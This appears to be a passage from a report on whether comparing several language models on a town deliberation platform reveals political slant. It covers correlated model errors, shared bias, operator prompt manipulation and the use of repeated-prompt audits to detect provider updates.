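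Osman and colleagues discarded posts on which the answers conflicted, to find each model's stable positions. An operator should keep those posts, because a model might vote evenly on bypass proposals but consistently favour the bypass in the summaries that residents will read.

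## Whether comparing several models exposes bias

Testing a single model for slant requires a standard of neutrality, such as equal approval from both sides, and a town may lack the time or money to apply one. Comparing several models looks quicker and cheaper. The platform gives them the same question or task and shows where their answers or votes differ. If one model favours the bypass, its answer should stand out from the others.

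### How the comparison works

A town could compare models in four steps:

1. The operator fixes the question, the documents and the instructions, so that every model receives the same input.
2. Each model answers several times, without access to the other models' answers.
3. The platform shows the models' votes and reasons side by side.
4. Software marks the points on which the models differ, and people look into them.

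For the bypass, residents might see this:

| Model | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | For | Lorries would leave the town centre |
| B | For | The traffic study predicts 40% fewer lorries on the high street |
| C | Against | The road would cut the footpath to the school |

The models' answers split two to one for the bypass, but Model C's reason is more useful than that count. A resident who had never heard of the footpath now knows to ask about it, and someone at the council can check the route on a map.

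Some existing software partly supports this kind of comparison. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a website where a user debates a question with two models, Command R and Llama 3.3, while a third model moderates. Each message is labelled with the model that wrote it. However, the two debaters read each other's messages, and the developers gave them different prompts because Command R did badly with long ones. These choices are reasonable for a discussion tool, but they mean that a difference between the debaters could come from the prompts or the order of speaking rather than the models themselves.

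A comparison exposes bias only if four things are true:

- The models' slants differ.
- The difference shows in the task that the platform compares.
- The operator has chosen the models, documents and instructions fairly.
- Participants notice the differences and use them well.

An operator has the most control over which task it uses to compare the models, and little control over whether their slants differ. Since a model's votes may not predict the slant of its writing, the operator should compare the kind of text that residents will read, such as summaries.

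### Do different models make different mistakes?

Most of the relevant research concerns questions with right answers. Different models' errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which probably explains part of this agreement, but comparing models that all choose the same wrong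 option still wouldn't reveal the error.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models shared the most errors. A town that picked the best model from each of five companies could therefore end up with five that fail on the same questions.

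Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same problem in 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When several got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares ways of using the panel. The first and last rows are calculated from the models' published scores.

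| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Average model | 0.746 |
| Majority of the 15 models | 0.843 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one of the 15 models | 0.984 |
| Majority of 15 independent models of average accuracy | about 0.98 |

The majority vote beat the average model but lost to each of the best four. Weak models lowered its score a little, since the vote of the worst model (0.577) counted as much as that of the best. But 15 equally imperfect models would have done far better if their mistakes had been independent. However, the researchers knew which model was best only because they had an answer key, which a town choosing a model to help discuss its bypass would not have.

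Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, and a reader would have no way to tell which answer was right. Manrique and colleagues are therefore generous in taking the figure of 0.984 to mean that the models collectively have the answer, although no vote can extract it.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is really worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. If k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, then

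effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding models soon stops helping, because the result can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, however many there are. The first five models alone gave 1.96. The same calculation for the human annotators gave 5.8, so people differed from one another much more than the models did.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. More worryingly for a platform, the models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them. If their errors were independent, nine models of that accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate models more weight, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated.

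### Choosing models that differ

An operator could instead look for models that fail in different ways. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with 38 models from 20 providers. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used compression software, of the kind that shrinks computer files, to measure how much structure two answers share. If two answers take up 400 and 500 bytes when compressed separately and 700 when compressed together, the distance between them is

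(700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6

Two identical answers would score close to 0. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that the answers' length and mix of characters could explain.

There are 501,942 ways to choose five models out of 38. Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse sets and compared them with equally accurate sets on ten benchmarks, by majority vote:

| Per 100 questions | Diverse sets | Comparison sets |
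|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Selection removed about one wrong answer in ten, a useful but limited gain. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer. When four models out of five had to agree, the diverse sets left more questions undecided and were no more accurate on the rest. On a platform, people would have to settle the undecided questions, so a more diverse panel would also mean more work for the clerk.

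Using models from different families does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the same evidence on 300 claims. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The researchers also measured how closely two models' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 is what their accuracy alone would predict and 1 is a perfect match. Gemma and the large Qwen model scored 0.78, while the large Qwen model and a smaller one from the same family scored 0.52.

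The reason seems to be that both larger models often answered that there wasn't enough evidence where the smaller one gave a verdict. In one case, the evidence described two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque but didn't name them. The smaller model accepted the claim, and the two larger ones declined to because the names were missing. Models from rival companies can evidently share inclinations as well as factual errors, so they could also share a slant.

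### From shared errors to a shared slant

These studies counted wrong answers, so applying them to political slant is an inference. Two models could make the same mistakes about Colombian law and still disagree about taxes. Questions of values also have no answer key, so a lean on them is harder to measure.

More direct evidence suggests that models share much of their slant too. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where one of the researchers works. The study measured perceived rather than actual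 slant, and some of the models are now old. But a resident comparing only those models would have found little to reveal the slant on these 18 questions.

Other studies also found similarities between models. On the Swiss questionnaire, Barmettler's models had an average agreement of 92.3% with one another, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families tended to push edited posts in the same direction. But people in the American study rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

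A simple calculation shows why this matters. Imagine scoring answers about the bypass from 0 (entirely against) to 100 (entirely in favour), with 50 for a fair answer. Every model leans towards the bypass by a shared 8 points, plus or minus a deviation of its own. These deviations average zero and have an SD of 4. Five such models might score:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
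| Score | 53 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 58 |

Averaging five models shrinks the deviations, because positive and negative ones partly cancel. Their SD falls from 4 to 4/√5, or about 1.8. With 100 models it would fall to 0.4. But every score includes the shared 8 points, so the average does too, however many models the operator adds. With five models, the typical distance from a fair answer, counting both parts, falls only from √(8² + 4²), or 8.9 points, to √(8² + 1.8²), or 8.2.

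Even this assumes that the deviations are independent. If they were as correlated as the errors that Kohli measured, five models would provide only about as much information as two independent ones, and the SD would be 2.9 instead of 1.8.

Displaying the scores separately doesn't reveal the bias the models share either. Residents would see scores from 53 to 63 and might reasonably take Model C, in the middle, as the balanced one. Model A is the closest to fair, but it would look opposed to the bypass. A perfectly fair model, with a score of 50, would look even more biased. Selecting for diversity might widen the range, but it would help with the shared bias only if it added models that lean against the bypass.

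### Four sources of bias

Whether a comparison works depends on where the bias comes from. The table takes the same five models and adds three kinds of change.

| What happens | A | B | C | D | E | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the models share a slant | 53 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 63 | A standard from outside the panel |
| A provider tampers with Model C | 53 | 55 | 78 | 61 | 63 | Comparing the models |
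| The operator's prompt favours the bypass | 63 | 65 | 68 | 71 | 73 | Comparing runs with and without the prompt |
| An update changes Model A | 61 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 63 | Comparing Model A with its earlier answers |

Comparing several models exposes bias best when only one provider has tampered with its model. If Grok's remarks about South Africa had appeared beside four other models' answers about the high street, they would have been obvious. But the altered system prompt probably did not apply to Grok's API, so a platform that used the API might have found nothing wrong by comparing models.

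Subtle tampering is also much harder to detect. Even when nobody has interfered, a model's score typically differs from the average of the other four by √(4² + 4²/4), or about 4.5 points. A gap would have to reach about 9 points to stand out clearly from this ordinary variation. If a provider moved Model C from 58 to 62, its score would still look normal, falling between those of D and E.

Detecting a slant that all the models share requires a standard from outside the panel. Residents from both sides could rate the answers, as in Stray's test of equal approval, or people could list the main arguments in advance and check which ones each model mentions. Both methods require the town to do the work that comparing models seemed to save.

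An instruction from the operator can shift every model by the same amount, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. In the table, each score rises by 10 points, so the models differ as much as before. The American study of perceived slant suggests that such shifts are easy to produce, since a short instruction asking for neutrality significantly reduced the slant people perceived. An instruction with the opposite purpose could presumably increase it.

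Catching this requires running each model twice on the same question, once with the operator's full instructions and once with only the minimum needed to get an answer. The 10-point rise then shows up in all five models. The operator should not do this alone, because an operator willing to slant the prompt could also slant the baseline. Outsiders need the complete prompt, the documents and the exact model names to repeat the runs. They should also ask the question in reverse, as in a test of one model's votes, because a leading question can push all the models the same way.

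An operator can also cheat by choosing which models to show. Suppose an operator tries ten models, and four favour the bypass while six oppose it. If the operator shows only the four supporters and one opponent, every vote on the page is real, but readers see a four-to-one majority for the bypass. The simplest protection is to publish the list of models before running any of them and then show every result, including refusals.

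### Repeating fixed prompts

In the last row of the table, an update moves Model A, previously the fairest model, from 53 to 61, making it less fair. The update also narrows the models' range from 53–63 to 55–63, so they seem to agree more than before. Anyone looking only at the current answers would find this reassuring.

A repeated-prompt audit can catch such a change. The town writes a fixed set of questions, puts them to each model every week or month, and saves the answers. It also has to know how much the answers vary without such a change. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, reordering the same evidence changed whether the result was right on 8% of claims. A town can measure its own figure by running the whole set twice on the same day, with the documents in a different order the second time.

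Suppose the town's audit has 100 yes-or-no questions about the bypass, and eight answers usually change between runs. After an update, eight answers change again. If four move towards the bypass and four away from it, there is no sign of a new slant. If all eight move towards it, the shift is probably not random, because random changes would all go that way only once in 256 times (½⁸). The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. A weekly audit would still have about an 18% chance of at least one such false alarm in a year, so the town should repeat a suspicious run before accusing anybody.

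The audit can detect a change only on the subjects it covers. An instruction to insert one topic into every reply would show up almost anywhere, but an instruction about the bypass would not affect answers about library hours. Some questions should stay private so that a provider can't prepare for them. Including a model that the town has downloaded and runs itself also helps, because its files stay the same until the town replaces them. If that model's answers shift along with the rest, the cause is probably a change in the documents or the instructions, not an update by a provider.

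A change in a model's answers does not prove bias either, since the provider may have improved them by correcting an error. And if the model was already slanted when the audit began, unchanged answers mean that it is still slanted.

### What people do with several answers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether participants in a deliberation spot a slant more often when they see several models' answers side by side. The closest evidence, from the American study of 24 models, shows that people can judge slant in paired answers when researchers ask them to. Residents reading about a bypass would not be asked to do this. In a study by Turkstra and colleagues, all 12 people who tried ArgsBase said it helped them consider several perspectives, but the study didn't test whether they could detect bias.

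Research on advice from several AI systems suggests that people may give too much weight to agreement among them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in an online experiment made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept an initially correct answer when most of the advisers were wrong.

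| Prediction | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people far more willing to trust their own judgement. But when five advisers split three to two, seeing the advice no longer improved people's accuracy significantly, and some participants said that disagreement confused them.

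Several agreeing models may also persuade people more than one model does. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five chatbots that all took the same side and presented the same content. People moved further towards the chatbots' position when there were several, and felt more pressure to agree. Five chatbots had no more effect than three, and some people who talked with five moved the other way. If five models share an 8-point slant, putting all five on the page as a safeguard could therefore increase the slant's influence.

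When a question has a right answer, agreement between models can be a useful signal that their answer is correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help switched to the AIs' answer more readily when the AIs agreed, and were more often right as a result. In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a second opinion from a person or another AI model made people less likely to follow bad advice from the first model, but also more likely to reject good advice.

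Disagreement is easy to misread too, because even excellent models will often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel would split if its members made their mistakes independently. They count a split as at least two votes on each side. If each of K models is right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, then

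chance of a split = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

A split among models, where at least two disagree with the majority, doesn't show that any of them is biased. Five models that are each right 80% of the time would split on about 26% of questions, although the majority would be right on 94%. At least one model would dissent on 67% of questions, and if a platform flagged every dissent, residents would soon learn to ignore the flags. With 20 models that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet the panel splits on 61% of questions.

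Models can also agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement gives no sign of the error. Sasahara and colleagues show that this should be very rare among independent models. Five models that are each 80% accurate would all be wrong about three times in 10,000. But that estimate depends on independence, and the panel Kohli tested was wrong on 9% of its unanimous verdicts.

A platform can avoid some of these problems by collecting the models' reasons without counting their votes. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of mentioning the footpath in its summary, independently of the others. The chance that most mention it is 16%, so a summary limited to points that most models raised would usually leave it out. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the five were equivalent to only two independent models, that chance would be roughly 51%, still well above the 30%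 for a single model. The longer list will include some invented or trivial points, so a person has to check each one against the residents' comments before it goes on the page.
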